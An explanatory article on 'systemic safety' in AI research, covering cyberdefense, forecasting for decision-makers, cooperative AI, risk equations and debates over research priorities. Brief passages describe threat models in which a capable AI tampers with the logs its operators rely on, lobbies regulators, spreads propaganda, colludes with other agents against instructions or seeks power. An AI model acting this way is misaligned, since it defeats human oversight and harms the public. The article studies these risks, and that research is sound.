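# Systemic safety: machine learning for cyberdefense, institutional decision-making and cooperation

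## What systemic safety means and where the idea came from

Systemic safety is a branch of AI safety research that aims to reduce hazards in the setting in which people build and use AI systems. That setting includes the software that runs alongside them, the institutions that direct them, and the people and machines they interact with. Most AI safety research instead works on the model itself, for instance by training it to be honest or testing how it behaves under attack.

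The idea took its present form in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda that Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt wrote in 2021 for people working in machine learning (ML), the branch of computing in which programs learn from data. Hendrycks has since become director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. In a plain-language summary of the agenda, Hendrycks (2023), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, put its four problem areas as questions, which come to roughly this:

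- Robustness: how can a system stay reliable when someone attacks it or when something very unusual happens?
- Monitoring: how can operators spot anomalies, malicious use and functions that nobody meant a model to have?
- Alignment: how can researchers get models to represent human values, which are hard to specify, and to pursue them safely?
- Systemic safety: how can ML itself reduce the wider risks in how people handle ML systems?

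The last area departed most from earlier agendas. The best known of these is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares it with the 2021 agenda and finds that the 2016 paper stays closer to alignment and robustness, while the 2021 agenda defines safety more broadly to include monitoring and systemic effects.

The definition of the fourth area rests on Hendrycks's claim that ML systems are more likely "to fail or be misdirected" where their surroundings are "insecure or turbulent". If an ML system controls a machine, an intruder can take over that machine through a flaw in the ordinary software running alongside the system, however well the system was trained. In a crisis, leaders who misread the other side's intentions can use even a perfectly reliable system to carry out a bad decision.

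The four authors limited the area to jobs that ML can do. They acknowledged that policy and governance work would be integral to safe deployment, but they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers, so they focused on what those readers could build. Their list of hazards had two entries, cybersecurity and decision-making, and they called it incomplete. They mentioned cooperation in a single sentence, as a topic that might emerge later, and added that tools for auditing the ML industry could one day belong to the area too.

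An early version of the agenda called this area "External Safety" and described its hazards as "contextual". The abstract of a later version renamed it "Systemic Safety" and described its aim as reducing systemic hazards. The new name was in regular use by 2022, and the area kept its two original directions.

In risk analysis, "systemic" had a meaning that "external" lacked. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to thinking about existential risks (those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential), uses a chemical plant to distinguish inherent hazards from systemic ones. The dangerous substances in the plant are an inherent hazard because they are part of what the plant is. A systemic hazard, such as poor management or a careless safety culture, comes from the broader sociotechnical system, meaning the machines together with the people, organisations,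 rules and infrastructure around them. Neither of these examples is external to the plant in any ordinary sense. Similarly, when an AI company skimps on testing because a competitor is about to release a product, the hazard is systemic but not external to the company.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also sorted risks by scale. Some risks involve a single AI system, such as how it responds to an anomaly. Others involve the organisation that operates it, such as theft of the model or staff seeing so many warnings that they stop reacting to them. The broadest risks involve society and its institutions, and the standard example is an AI arms race. Systemic safety mainly addresses the organisational and societal risks.

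Systemic safety is easily confused with system safety, an older engineering discipline. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, defines it as managing hazards, from identifying them to eliminating or controlling them, through analysis, design and management procedures. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which quotes her definition, presents system safety as an approach to the whole life of a system, including its hardware, software, organisation and human factors. Hendrycks and Mazeika borrowed freely from this tradition, but systemic safety in the 2021 sense is a much narrower idea, a short list of things for ML researchers to make.

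### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika used three terms from general risk analysis to show which part of a risk each kind of safety research addresses. A hazard is something that could cause harm. Exposure is how much people, property or systems come into contact with the hazard. Vulnerability is how susceptible they are to damage from it.

Influenza, the example in *Summary of ML Safety Course*, a set of notes on a course in the field, makes the terms easy to keep apart. The hazard is the flu itself, as common and as severe as it happens to be that winter. Exposure is how often a person meets possible carriers. Vulnerability is greater in someone who is old or in poor health. The three factors combine in what Hendrycks and Mazeika call a notional equation:

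Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication sign only means that the factors interact, and the equation isn't meant to be filled in with numbers. "Hazard" stands for both severity and prevalence. The equation is useful because it separates three ways of lowering the same risk. Someone afraid of flu can reduce exposure by avoiding crowds or reduce vulnerability by getting vaccinated, even if the virus is no milder. Each hazard has its own equation, and an analyst who wanted an overall figure would weight the hazards by their probabilities and add up the results.

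A longer form takes account of what happens after the harm has begun:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

Spare hospital beds raise the ability to cope with flu. Hendrycks and Mazeika added the "ability to cope" term with AI in mind. They suggest that if people lost control of a very capable system, the ability to cope might be zero, which would make the risk infinite. This vividly conveys that some accidents allow no recovery, but it is less helpful for setting priorities, because any two hazards with zero in the denominator have equally infinite risk, however unlikely one of them is.

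They match each of the four research areas to one or more factors in the equation. Alignment makes the hazard inherent in the model rarer or less severe. Monitoring lowers exposure, because operators who notice a hazard can avoid it. Robustness lowers vulnerability. Systemic safety is supposed to lower all three factors for hazards that arise in the wider system. Their example of a data leak through an outside supplier shows how that could work: a company can choose suppliers it trusts more (hazard), keep them out of the rooms where it stores sensitive data (exposure), and encrypt the data so that a thief cannot read it (vulnerability).

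Systemic safety can act on every factor in the equation, and this breadth is a drawback when choosing what to work on. The equation can show which factors a proposed tool would affect, but not how strongly it would affect them, or whether an hour spent on it would do more good than an hour spent on alignment. Hendrycks and Mazeika also did not assign the ability to cope to any of their four areas, although it is the factor that later work on societal resilience addressed most directly.

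The three-part scheme also appears outside work on existential risk. *AI risk* (2024), an article in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, takes hazard, exposure and vulnerability from research on natural and other disasters and applies them to AI risk in general. Its background includes the European Union's risk-based AI Act.

### The three strands

Machine learning for cyberdefense uses ML to protect computer systems, including those that hold and run AI models. The 2021 agenda proposes many research directions, such as models that detect intruders and impersonators, recognise disguised malicious code, or notice when a program sends data it shouldn't over a network. Models could also predict the next phase of an attack in progress. Researchers would judge these warnings by how early they came, how many were correct, how many real attacks they caught, and how well the model explained them.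 Another task is automatic patching, in which a model changes a program's code to remove a security flaw that older tools would only have flagged. The agenda calls for "clearly defensive" techniques, but its list includes tools that search code for flaws, which attackers can also use.

The second strand, AI for institutional decision-making, aims to help political leaders and military commanders judge what is going on and what might follow. One half of it is forecasting. Human forecasters already give probabilities for events such as an election result or the spread of an epidemic, and others score them on correctness and on calibration, the match between the probabilities they state and how often the events happen. An ML system might draw on more information and work faster. To test one, researchers could give it only data from before a pivotal historical event and see what probability it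 assigns to that event. The other half is advice, where a system proposes options, finds similar past cases and raises considerations that a leader has missed. The 2021 paper called the approach speculative and warned that people might rely too heavily on a forecasting tool, or take larger risks because they had one.

Cooperative AI became the third strand when Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) gave it a full entry beside the other two in *Open problems in AI X-Risk*. Their post was the fifth in a series called Pragmatic AI Safety and was written for readers already concerned with existential risk, whereas the 2021 agenda was for an academic audience. Work in this strand aims to make failures of cooperation rarer and less severe, both among AI systems and between AI systems and people. Many such failures are social dilemmas, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all lose if none cooperates.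 The parties can get stuck in a bad outcome that none of them can escape by acting alone. Woodside and Hendrycks excluded the ordinary problem of getting a robot and a person to communicate during a shared job. One concrete task they list is building a reputation system for AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps), so that an agent can find out how another has behaved before making a deal with it.

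Three years later, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, divided the possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Collusion fits awkwardly with the other two because it is itself a kind of cooperation, in which some agents work together at the expense of others or against their instructions. Woodside and Hendrycks had already recognized this problem and wanted researchers to avoid methods that teach both cooperation and collusion.

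### A widening list

By this point "systemic safety" had more than one meaning. The 2021 agenda dealt with surroundings that make AI systems go wrong. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote about system-level risks, such as malicious uses of AI and poor judgement. Woodside and Hendrycks described the area even more loosely, as using AI to further the goals of longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly for what people should do now) and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). They added that the work would improve the background conditions for AI safety.

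A later textbook by Hendrycks, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, extends the list. Its section *Systemic Safety* still includes better forecasting, but it covers engineered pandemics and disinformation as well as cyber-attacks, all threats that AI may make worse and that research using AI may help to reduce. The emphasis has partly shifted from protecting AI systems to protecting the world, perhaps from other people's use of AI. Securing the computers on which a company keeps its models is an example of the first aim, and using AI to detect a new pathogen is an example of the second. Both may be worth doing, but an argument for the first does not automatically support the second.

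Similar ideas have appeared under other names. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda for highly capable AI, uses the term "societal readiness". Its proposals include building tools to patch critical infrastructure quickly, before AI makes attacks on it easier, and sequencing the genetic material in wastewater to find fragments whose numbers are growing exponentially, an early sign of a pandemic. The British government used the phrase "systemic AI safety" for a programme of research grants.

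### Where opinions divide

Supporters of systemic safety argue that a well-made model is still dangerous in a badly secured or badly governed setting, and that ML researchers have skills that could improve the setting. Some critics think safety research should stay focused on the models themselves. Woodside and Hendrycks recorded objections to their own proposal, including that AI systems will probably be about equally safe or unsafe whoever holds them, so time spent on cybersecurity will not help.

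Other critics worry about side effects. Much of this work is dual-use, meaning that the same tool or finding can be used to protect or to harm. It may also have capabilities externalities, the field's term for the effect when safety research makes AI systems more capable in general. Because of this concern, Woodside and Hendrycks called their own entry on decision-making tentative and said that work should be discouraged if it turned out to advance general capabilities.

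Two related views focus more on society and its technology than on the AI system. Advocates of societal resilience want societies to become better at resisting, absorbing, recovering from and adapting to shocks, including those that AI may cause. Defensive accelerationists (often abbreviated d/acc) want to speed up protective technologies ahead of those that favour attack or concentrate power. Both groups would welcome a tool that patches software or detects an epidemic early. Neither needs to call it AI safety research, and people who have never heard the term might build such a tool anyway.

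## The case for treating the surroundings of AI as part of its safety

One argument for systemic safety compares AI to nuclear weapons. In the 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues describe nuclear weapons as a reliable technology that became especially unsafe during the Cold War, when misunderstandings and political turbulence led to several close calls. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Leaders in such a crisis have strong feelings and little time or foresight, and more reliable weapons do not improve their judgement. Similarly, an AI system that faithfully does what its operators want could be dangerous if those operators judge poorly under pressure.

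The example shows that reliability is not enough for safety, but it is less useful for choosing remedies. The agenda asserts that there were close calls without examining any of them, so a reader can't tell whether a forecasting tool would have helped in a particular crisis, or whether better communication between the two governments would have helped more. The analogy is also imperfect in a way that matters for priorities, because a warhead has no aims and nearly all of the danger comes from the people who control it. An AI system might pursue a goal that its operators never gave it, in which case wise operators would reduce the danger but not remove it.

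A different case in the agenda avoids this difficulty. Boeing made unsafe design choices in its 737 MAX airliner to keep pace with competitors, and it pressured inspectors. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Here the surroundings made the machine itself unsafe. Competition also affects how much testing an AI company does, so the case should worry even someone who cares only about the quality of AI models. But it's hard to see how an intrusion detector or a forecasting tool would have slowed Boeing down. Hendrycks and colleagues use the case to argue for starting safety research early, so that regulators have solutions ready to require.

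### Stolen and hijacked models

Woodside and Hendrycks write that it will matter very little whether AI systems are aligned if people or other AI systems can hack them. An intruder might alter a model so that it pursues other goals, or take over the ordinary software through which it acts. An intruder might also copy the model and run it where its makers can't monitor it. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that, unlike earlier weapons, powerful AI systems could be stolen and spread by copying and pasting.

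The argument needs very few assumptions for hijacking, but for theft it also depends on what the thief would have done otherwise. Woodside and Hendrycks concede that reckless actors may be able to develop such systems themselves, in which case security delays them, and the value of the delay depends on what others do in the meantime.

Both arguments support protecting AI systems in particular. The case for better cyberdefense everywhere depends on a longer chain of events, described by Hendrycks and Mazeika. Cyberattacks could take down power grids and other infrastructure, the turmoil could lead to conflict between great powers, and governments in conflict would search for devastating weapons, including AI weapons. Each step is plausible, but if the attacks, the conflict, the search and its success each had a 50 per cent chance once the previous step had happened, the whole sequence would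 have a probability of about 6 per cent. That might be enough to justify the work if the outcome is catastrophic, but nobody knows how much of that risk a better malware detector would remove.

### What better intrusion detection would change

The theft of a model's weights illustrates the risk equation. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Suppose an AI company installs a better intrusion detector, a program that watches its network for signs of a break-in.

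The hazard is the thieves, in both number and capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that adversaries attack less often and less forcefully when attacking has greater downsides for them, so detection may reduce the hazard through deterrence. A criminal gang looking for something to sell may move on to an easier target, but an intelligence agency that can spend years on the theft probably won't.

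Exposure changes most. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the company caps outgoing traffic at 100 megabits per second. Copying them would then take about 22 hours. If the detector raises the alarm after an hour and staff cut the connection at once, the thief gets less than 5 per cent of the weights. Without the cap, a connection a hundred times faster would copy all of them in under 15 minutes, well before the alarm.

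The detector barely changes vulnerability at first, because it neither encrypts the weights nor repairs the flaw that let the intruder in. Vulnerability may fall later if investigators use the detector's records to find that flaw. It could also rise, since the detector is itself software with access to the network and may have its own flaws. The detector gives the company some ability to cope, because the company will know about the theft and can warn others, but it cannot recover the stolen copy.

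All of this assumes that somebody acts on the alarm. On a network with ten million events a day, a detector that wrongly flags one event in 10,000 produces 1,000 false alarms daily, enough that staff could miss a real one.

The equation helps to organise this reasoning, but it is only notional, so an analyst who thinks the detector halves both hazard and exposure can't conclude that the risk falls by three-quarters. Thieves who learn of the detector may start copying in small pieces that look like ordinary traffic, which would undo some of the gain. The equation also has no term for delay. If the thief would have trained a similar model within a year anyway, the detector delays them by up to a year, and the analyst has to judge separately how much that delay matters.

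### Safety as a property of the whole system

The benefits of some research are harder to trace than those of a detector. Hendrycks and Mazeika defend such work, arguing that it is simplistic to require every study to show how it directly reduces a risk. Older methods of accident analysis start from a failure and work back along a chain of events to a "root cause". In complex systems, they argue, causes form loops, reinforce one another and act from a distance, so the chain omits much of what made the accident possible.

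This argument draws on the work of Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. "Safety is a system property, not a component property," she writes in a passage reproduced in *System safety engineering* (2014), an essay on her work. She calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and nobody can find it by inspecting the parts one at a time. The trade magazine Control reports her remark that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because of problems in the design and in how components interact. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* extends the analysis to social and organisational structures.

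The Flash Crash of 2010, which the agenda discusses under robustness, is a good illustration. Automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements, created a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. Testing each program on its own could easily have missed the loop. Woodside and Hendrycks imagine something similar with superintelligent AIs. Each is fully aligned with one person, but the AIs and their owners still end up in a conflict that leaves them all worse off. This is a strong argument for looking beyond the model, because the outcome is bad even though alignment has succeeded.

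Hendrycks and Mazeika use the emergence argument to derive a list of diffuse factors that deserve attention. They include the staff and computing power a safety team gets, the cost of adding a safety feature, deadlines, competition, the judgement of leaders, and safety culture (the attitudes of a system's creators towards safety). Leveson considers safety culture the most important factor to fix. ML researchers can build tools relevant to some of these factors, but most are matters for managers and regulators, so the emergence argument supports a much broader programme than the three strands.

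It could also justify almost any research, since nearly every piece of research affects some contributing factor. Leveson's own method is stricter. It requires engineers to state safety constraints, which are rules about how parts of the system must relate to one another, and to identify what enforces them. One of her examples, cited in *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), is that the power must never be on while the access door is open. An AI company could adopt the constraint that no employee acting alone can copy the model's weights, then check whether its access controls enforce it. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for some of this discipline too. Their worksheet for researchers has separate questions on direct and diffuse effects, and anyone who claims a diffuse effect has to name the contributing factor.

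The harder problem is finding evidence. Researchers could establish that smoking causes lung cancer, even though not every smoker gets it, by comparing very large numbers of people. Nobody can compare many worlds that did and did not have good cyberdefense when powerful AI arrived, so supporters have to rely on evidence from aviation, chemical plants and similar industries, which learned much of what they know from accidents they survived.

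### Layered defences

The last argument is that several imperfect protections are better than one. Safety engineers often illustrate this with the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each slice is a defence, the holes are its weaknesses, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how Reason developed the model over about ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall. Hendrycks and colleagues drew their four research areas as slices in a figure they called highly simplified. They argued that safety needs work in every area because an aligned model may still go wrong in an unprecedented situation or run on software that an attacker has compromised.

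They use a wet floor to illustrate the three kinds of protection. A warning sign keeps people away (monitoring), a fall is less likely to badly injure a young adult than an elderly person (robustness), and a fan dries the floor (systemic safety). These protections combine well because they fail for different reasons. For example, a power cut would stop the fan but leave the sign in place.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has k nines, where

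k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so 90 per cent success is one nine and 99.99 per cent is four. Suppose two layers each stop 90 per cent of attacks and fail independently. An attack gets through both with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes two nines, and a third such layer would add another. Hendrycks and Mazeika put a high value on each one. In a simple model where existential catastrophe strikes at random at a constant rate, an extra nine makes civilisation last ten times longer on average.

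Now suppose each layer still stops 90 per cent of attacks on its own, but all the layers share a weakness that lets 5 per cent through. If their other failures are independent, two layers together let through about 5.3 per cent, or roughly 1.3 nines, and adding more layers with the same weakness cannot bring the figure below 5 per cent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven ways of failing, and makes the general point that if all the techniques failed under exactly the same conditions, combining them would add no protection.

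Systemic safety has an advantage because protections around an AI system, such as a locked server room, are unlikely to fail for the same reason as the method used to train it. The advantage shrinks when those protections also depend on AI. If a company's intrusion detector, model monitor and advisory system for leaders all run on the same language model, an input that fools one may fool the others.

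A capable AI could itself become the shared weakness. In *Engineering a safer world*, a 2026 essay named after Leveson's book, a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute warns that AI can "act back" on the institutions meant to control it. It might tamper with the logs its operator relies on, lobby a regulator or spread propaganda among voters. A chemical plant does none of these things, so lessons from industrial safety should be applied to AI with care.

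Leveson's work is also awkward support for the layering argument. Control reports her view that industry must move beyond its traditional reliance on redundancy and treat safety as a problem of control. A backup helps when a part breaks, but when an accident happens because working parts interact badly, adding parts may create new interactions.

### The 2022 ratings

Woodside and Hendrycks rated each strand's importance, neglectedness and tractability on a scale of one to three dots. Hendrycks and Mazeika published the same scores that year and described them as rough estimates.

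| Strand | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML for cyberdefense | 2: keeps powerful systems from reckless actors, who may build their own anyway | 3: security researchers lack computing power | 3: applies existing ML, with no need for new fundamental research |
| ML for epistemics (forecasting and advice) | 2: useful for developing and deploying AI, but solves no fundamental safety problem | 3: few people care about expert forecasting, and fewer about ML for it | 2: applies existing ML, but lies fairly far outside what models of the time could do |
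| Cooperative AI | 3: the strand most targeted at existential risk from AI | 3: few researchers | 1: research on several agents making sequences of decisions is especially difficult |

Cooperative AI was rated the most important of the three strands and the least tractable. Nine of the twelve safety problems on the full list got three dots for importance, but cyberdefense and epistemics did not, so even the strongest advocates of this work rated two of its strands less important than most other safety research. Cyberdefense was the only one of the twelve with full marks for tractability, and the case for working on it in 2022 was largely that progress looked easy.

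The neglectedness scores need some caution. The 2021 agenda, which used the same three-dot scale, defined a problem as neglected if leading ML conferences consistently published few papers on it. By that measure, a subject can seem neglected even when security companies and security conferences give it a lot of attention. A shortage of computing power is also an odd reason to call a field neglected, since it describes what limits the people already working there. The 2021 scale also fits poorly with the emergence argument. Only work that "directly" reduces the risk of permanent catastrophe received two or three dots for importance, but supporters of systemic safety soon argued against requiring directness.

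### The sociotechnical tradition

Other researchers reached a similar conclusion. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in its summary of Roel Dobbe's paper *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, traces system safety to the aviation and aerospace industries of the 1950s, when engineered systems had become too complex to protect by analysing chains of events. Accidents emerged from the interaction of technology, its users, formal rules and informal culture, and the institute concludes that safety is inherently sociotechnical. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise argue that safety is not a property of a model.

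The AI Security Institute drew on this tradition when it invited proposals for research grants. Its *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* cites Dobbe on safety engineering, and Laura Weidinger and colleagues for sociotechnical research on how AI affects people and society. It uses misinformation to show the difference between work on a model and work on the system. Retraining a model to make fewer factual errors is work on the model, which the institute would not fund under this programme. Systemic work includes finding ways for people to trust legitimate content online, even when AI output is often unreliable.

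Hendrycks and his co-authors would accept much of this, since they cite Leveson too, but they worry chiefly about existential risk. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, asked about harm in schools, courts, hospitals and labour markets, mostly over the following two to five years, and expressed less interest in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to develop.

They also differ over what to produce. The 2021 agenda proposes tools for ML researchers to build, while the institute's examples include insurance markets, incident reporting and contingency plans for the sudden loss of an AI service. Both include automated threat detection, but an ML researcher can count a detector as progress once it catches more attacks in a test. An engineer in Dobbe's tradition would also want to know who receives an alarm at night and whether that person has the authority to disconnect the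 servers.

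## The case for keeping safety research on the models themselves

A critic can accept that an AI system's surroundings matter and still think safety researchers should leave them to others. Security companies already fight intruders and political scientists study institutions, but far fewer people work on what a highly capable model would try to do. Critics also doubt that work on cyberdefense, institutional decision-making and cooperation has much effect on the outcome they fear most, a system that is far more competent than people and pursues goals nobody wants.

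### Whose hands the system is in

Woodside and Hendrycks recorded a criticism of their own entry on cyberdefense, that the work is "just realpolitik" because it assumes AI systems are much safer in some people's hands than in others'. If nobody knows how to align a very capable system, a careful company's copy is about as dangerous as a stolen one, so better security only changes who causes the disaster.

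This objection gets weaker as alignment research succeeds. With no working method of alignment, the critics are close to right, apart from any time gained by delay. If a method exists but is burdensome, say because it takes months of extra testing, a careful developer will use it and a reckless one may not, so it matters a great deal who has the model. If alignment becomes easy and routine, nearly every system will do what its holder wants, and most of the remaining danger will come from what holders want.

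Thomas Woodside defended something like the middle case in his comments on *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an oil and gas engineer's review of a course that Hendrycks created. Woodside argues that if others steal a responsible developer's model and use it irresponsibly, this could contribute to a misalignment crisis. If so, security supports alignment rather than competing with it, because it keeps models with the developers most likely to use whatever alignment methods exist.

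The 2022 post gives a narrower criticism from people who doubt that even a nuclear war would permanently end humanity's prospects. They give little weight to the concern that attacks on power grids could lead to great-power conflict and then catastrophe. They might still want to secure particular ML models, but they see no use in better security in general. This distinction is reasonable, since the argument about model theft doesn't depend on war.

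### Splitting ten points of risk

Which research should take priority depends on how much risk each kind addresses, as well as what fraction of that risk it can remove. Suppose, as an invented example, that the total risk from AI is 10 points, with 2 from theft and misuse and 8 from misaligned goals. A security programme that halves the first part leaves a total of 9 points, while an alignment programme that cuts the second part by a quarter leaves 8. The alignment programme reduces total risk more, even though it removes a smaller fraction of the risk it targets.

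The ranking is easy to reverse:

| Assumptions | Risk left after security work | Risk left after alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points theft and misuse, 8 misaligned goals; alignment work removes a quarter of its part | 9 | 8 |
| 5 points each; alignment work removes a quarter of its part | 7.5 | 8.75 |
| 2 and 8; alignment work removes only a twentieth of its part | 9 | 9.6 |
| 2 and 8, but 3 of the 8 arise when careless people run stolen models; alignment work removes a quarter of its part | 7.5 | 8 |

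In the second row only the split has changed. If security work halves its part and alignment work removes a quarter of its own, security work removes more once theft and misuse make up more than a third of the total. In the third row the split is back to 2 and 8, but alignment has proved less tractable. Alignment work has to remove at least an eighth of its 8 points to match the security programme, and nobody knows in advance whether it will. The high tractability score that Woodside and Hendrycks gave cyberdefense matters in this case.

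The last row quantifies Woodside's reply. Halving theft now removes 1 point of misuse risk and 1.5 points of misalignment risk, so security work is again the better choice, even though the overall split between misuse and misalignment is unchanged. A critic who argues that security work is a poor choice because most of the risk comes from misaligned goals therefore also needs to say how much of that misalignment would occur in models controlled by their original developers.

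The example treats the two programmes as equally costly and the people in them as interchangeable, which makes whichever programme needs the rarer skills look better than it is. A network security specialist who retrains in alignment may remove much less risk than assumed in the table.

### The missing threat model

A threat model sets out who or what would cause a harm, by which steps, and where a protection would interrupt them. The engineer who reviewed the course knew industrial safety but had never worked in ML, and wanted to see the steps from current systems to catastrophe. The cyberdefense lectures covered compromised ML systems, wrecked infrastructure and geopolitical turbulence, but left the engineer unsure whether "ML safety" meant protecting humanity from misaligned systems or protecting ML systems from attackers. The forecasting lectures mentioned existential risk at the start,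 but the engineer thought they did little to develop the connection. The engineer also couldn't see why AI would solve game theory problems any better than economists do, though cooperative AI did seem relevant to disasters involving many AI systems.

The course also taught Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). The engineer noticed that none of the other lectures seemed to apply it. This is a gap, because the safety constraints that the method requires would have supplied most of a threat model.

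Some of these complaints arose because the course was about a month old and, as Woodside pointed out, its section on existential risk was unfinished. The engineer also conceded that a very specific threat model can mislead people, who may address that one scenario and think they have solved the problem.

Hendrycks said that he and his co-authors had deliberately left the links out of the 2021 agenda. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, ran his opinion with its summary of the paper. In it he wrote that they had avoided terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and mostly hinted at existential risk to avoid alienating ML researchers. He then gave the links, which were hijacked systems, the spread of powerful models (which he thought might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons) and rash decisions in a crisis.

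Hijacking is a usable threat model because it includes an attacker, a software flaw, a system under the attacker's control and an obvious place to intervene. The proposed link between institutional decision-making and AI safety includes no particular crisis, leader or mistake. Woodside and Hendrycks suggest a better link in passing, which is that a developer might release a system hastily because it overestimates a rival's lead. An accurate forecast of the rival's progress would remove that reason to hurry. This example is specific enough to show how the remedy could fail, since the forecast might confirm that the rival is ahead.

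They are similarly specific about cooperative AI. AI systems that work well together could restrain one that seeks power, but only if their combined power exceeds that system's. A researcher could at least begin to investigate whether that is likely.

### A label that covers too much

The word "safety" attracts goodwill and sometimes money, so researchers have a reason to apply it to work they would do anyway. If the label covers intrusion detection, political forecasting and bargaining between AI agents, it applies to almost all useful computing research, so it barely helps a student who wants to reduce catastrophic risk decide what to work on.

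In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe AI safety as "poorly defined and inconsistently measured", and argue that this leaves researchers confused about how to contribute. They used spectral analysis to extract a component of general capability from models' scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and then checked how closely each safety benchmark followed that component. Their post about the results, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, reports that across dozens of open language models, around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. A company could improve its score on such a benchmark by training a bigger model, then advertise the improvement as progress on safety.

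A highly correlated property can still be important, but the correlation suggests that special effort on it adds less, because much of the improvement would come with larger models anyway. The team therefore advises researchers to concentrate on safety problems that scale does not solve. The finding supports the objection to systemic safety only indirectly, since it concerns tests of models. But if relabelling is this easy when there is a test score to check, it is probably easier when the goal is to patch a power grid or inform a minister better.

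Hendrycks co-wrote *Safetywashing*, but three years earlier he had argued for a broad field. In the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that safety needs thousands of researchers and that over a third of the ML research community should work on it. He expected a larger community to make safety methods cheaper and developers more willing to adopt them. He argued that research concerned only with AGI would never recruit so many people, and he accused the alignment community of "textbook territorialism" towards researchers who didn't share its background.

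These two positions are compatible if the field is broad in its topics and strict about its measurements. Whether breadth helps also depends on what the new researchers work on. Suppose a wider definition brings in 1,000 researchers, and 50 of them work on problems related to catastrophe. Those problems gain 50 researchers, unless the other 950 draw funding and attention away from the people already working on them. Woodside and Hendrycks accepted in 2022 that researchers might have to cut back an area if it proved intractable or harmful.

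### Critch and Christiano on whether alignment is enough

In November 2020, Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, who both worried about existential risk, began arguing over much of this in public. Critch was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He and David Krueger had written a long report relating twenty-nine research directions to existential risk, which CHAI announced in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020). Christiano was an alignment researcher who, according to Filan (2021), had come to run the language model alignment team at OpenAI.

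*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) distinguished three terms. "Alignment" meant getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what a person or institution wants. "AI existential safety" meant preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction, while "AI safety" also covered smaller risks, such as those from self-driving cars. Separate terms are a partial remedy for dilution, and Christiano strongly agreed that they would help.

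They disagreed about how much alignment achieves. Critch wrote that most alignment research deals with one person and one AI system. He expected companies to sell powerful systems widely once they could align them with individual customers. He thought life would then become too fast and complicated for people to follow, and that society would need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account.

Critch illustrated the scale of the problem with a calculation. Imagine that AI systems take a million consequential actions, any of which could lead to disaster. To be even 55 per cent sure that all of them are safe, people need to be about 99.99994 per cent sure of each:

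0.9999994^1,000,000 ≈ 0.55

The calculation treats the actions as independent. It also partly supports the opposing view, because a failure rate below one in a million is very hard for either the model or society to achieve.

Critch also called contributions to alignment "generally unhelpful" to existential safety. Companies already have commercial reasons to make systems that do what customers want, he argued, so extra progress mainly lets them release powerful ones sooner and leaves less time to negotiate treaties. He thought technical researchers could do more good by preparing for "governance demands", meaning social and political pressure for AI to have certain effects or avoid others. Companies can more easily call a demand unreasonable when the technique for meeting it is ten years away than when it is one year away or already exists.

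He scored ten research areas out of ten for helpfulness to existential safety, and described the scores as entirely subjective.

| Research area | Score | Critch's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability in ML | 8 | May lead people to hold technology companies to account, as they already do drug companies |
| Interpretability (making a model's reasoning understandable to people) | 8 | Helps institutions that rely on AI understand one another well enough to cooperate |
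| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | Could help govern systems that act too fast for people to monitor |
| Fairness in ML | 6 | Responds to a demand that society already makes |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | Forces researchers to think about real people |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | Could limit harm to third parties, but mostly addresses accidents so far |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | Valuable when well targeted, but open to misuse |
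| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several interacting agents by reward) | 2 | Mostly helps companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines |
| Preference learning | 1 | Mostly helps companies sell products and advertisements |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | Mostly speeds up deployment |

Critch's premise supports the case for systemic safety better than his scores do. Interpretability, which tied for first, is research on models. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, the area on his list closest to cooperative AI, scored 2. Critch thought its most useful projects were those getting separately trained agents to cooperate, but he feared that even there machines might learn to cooperate without people. He did not score cyberdefense or forecasting.

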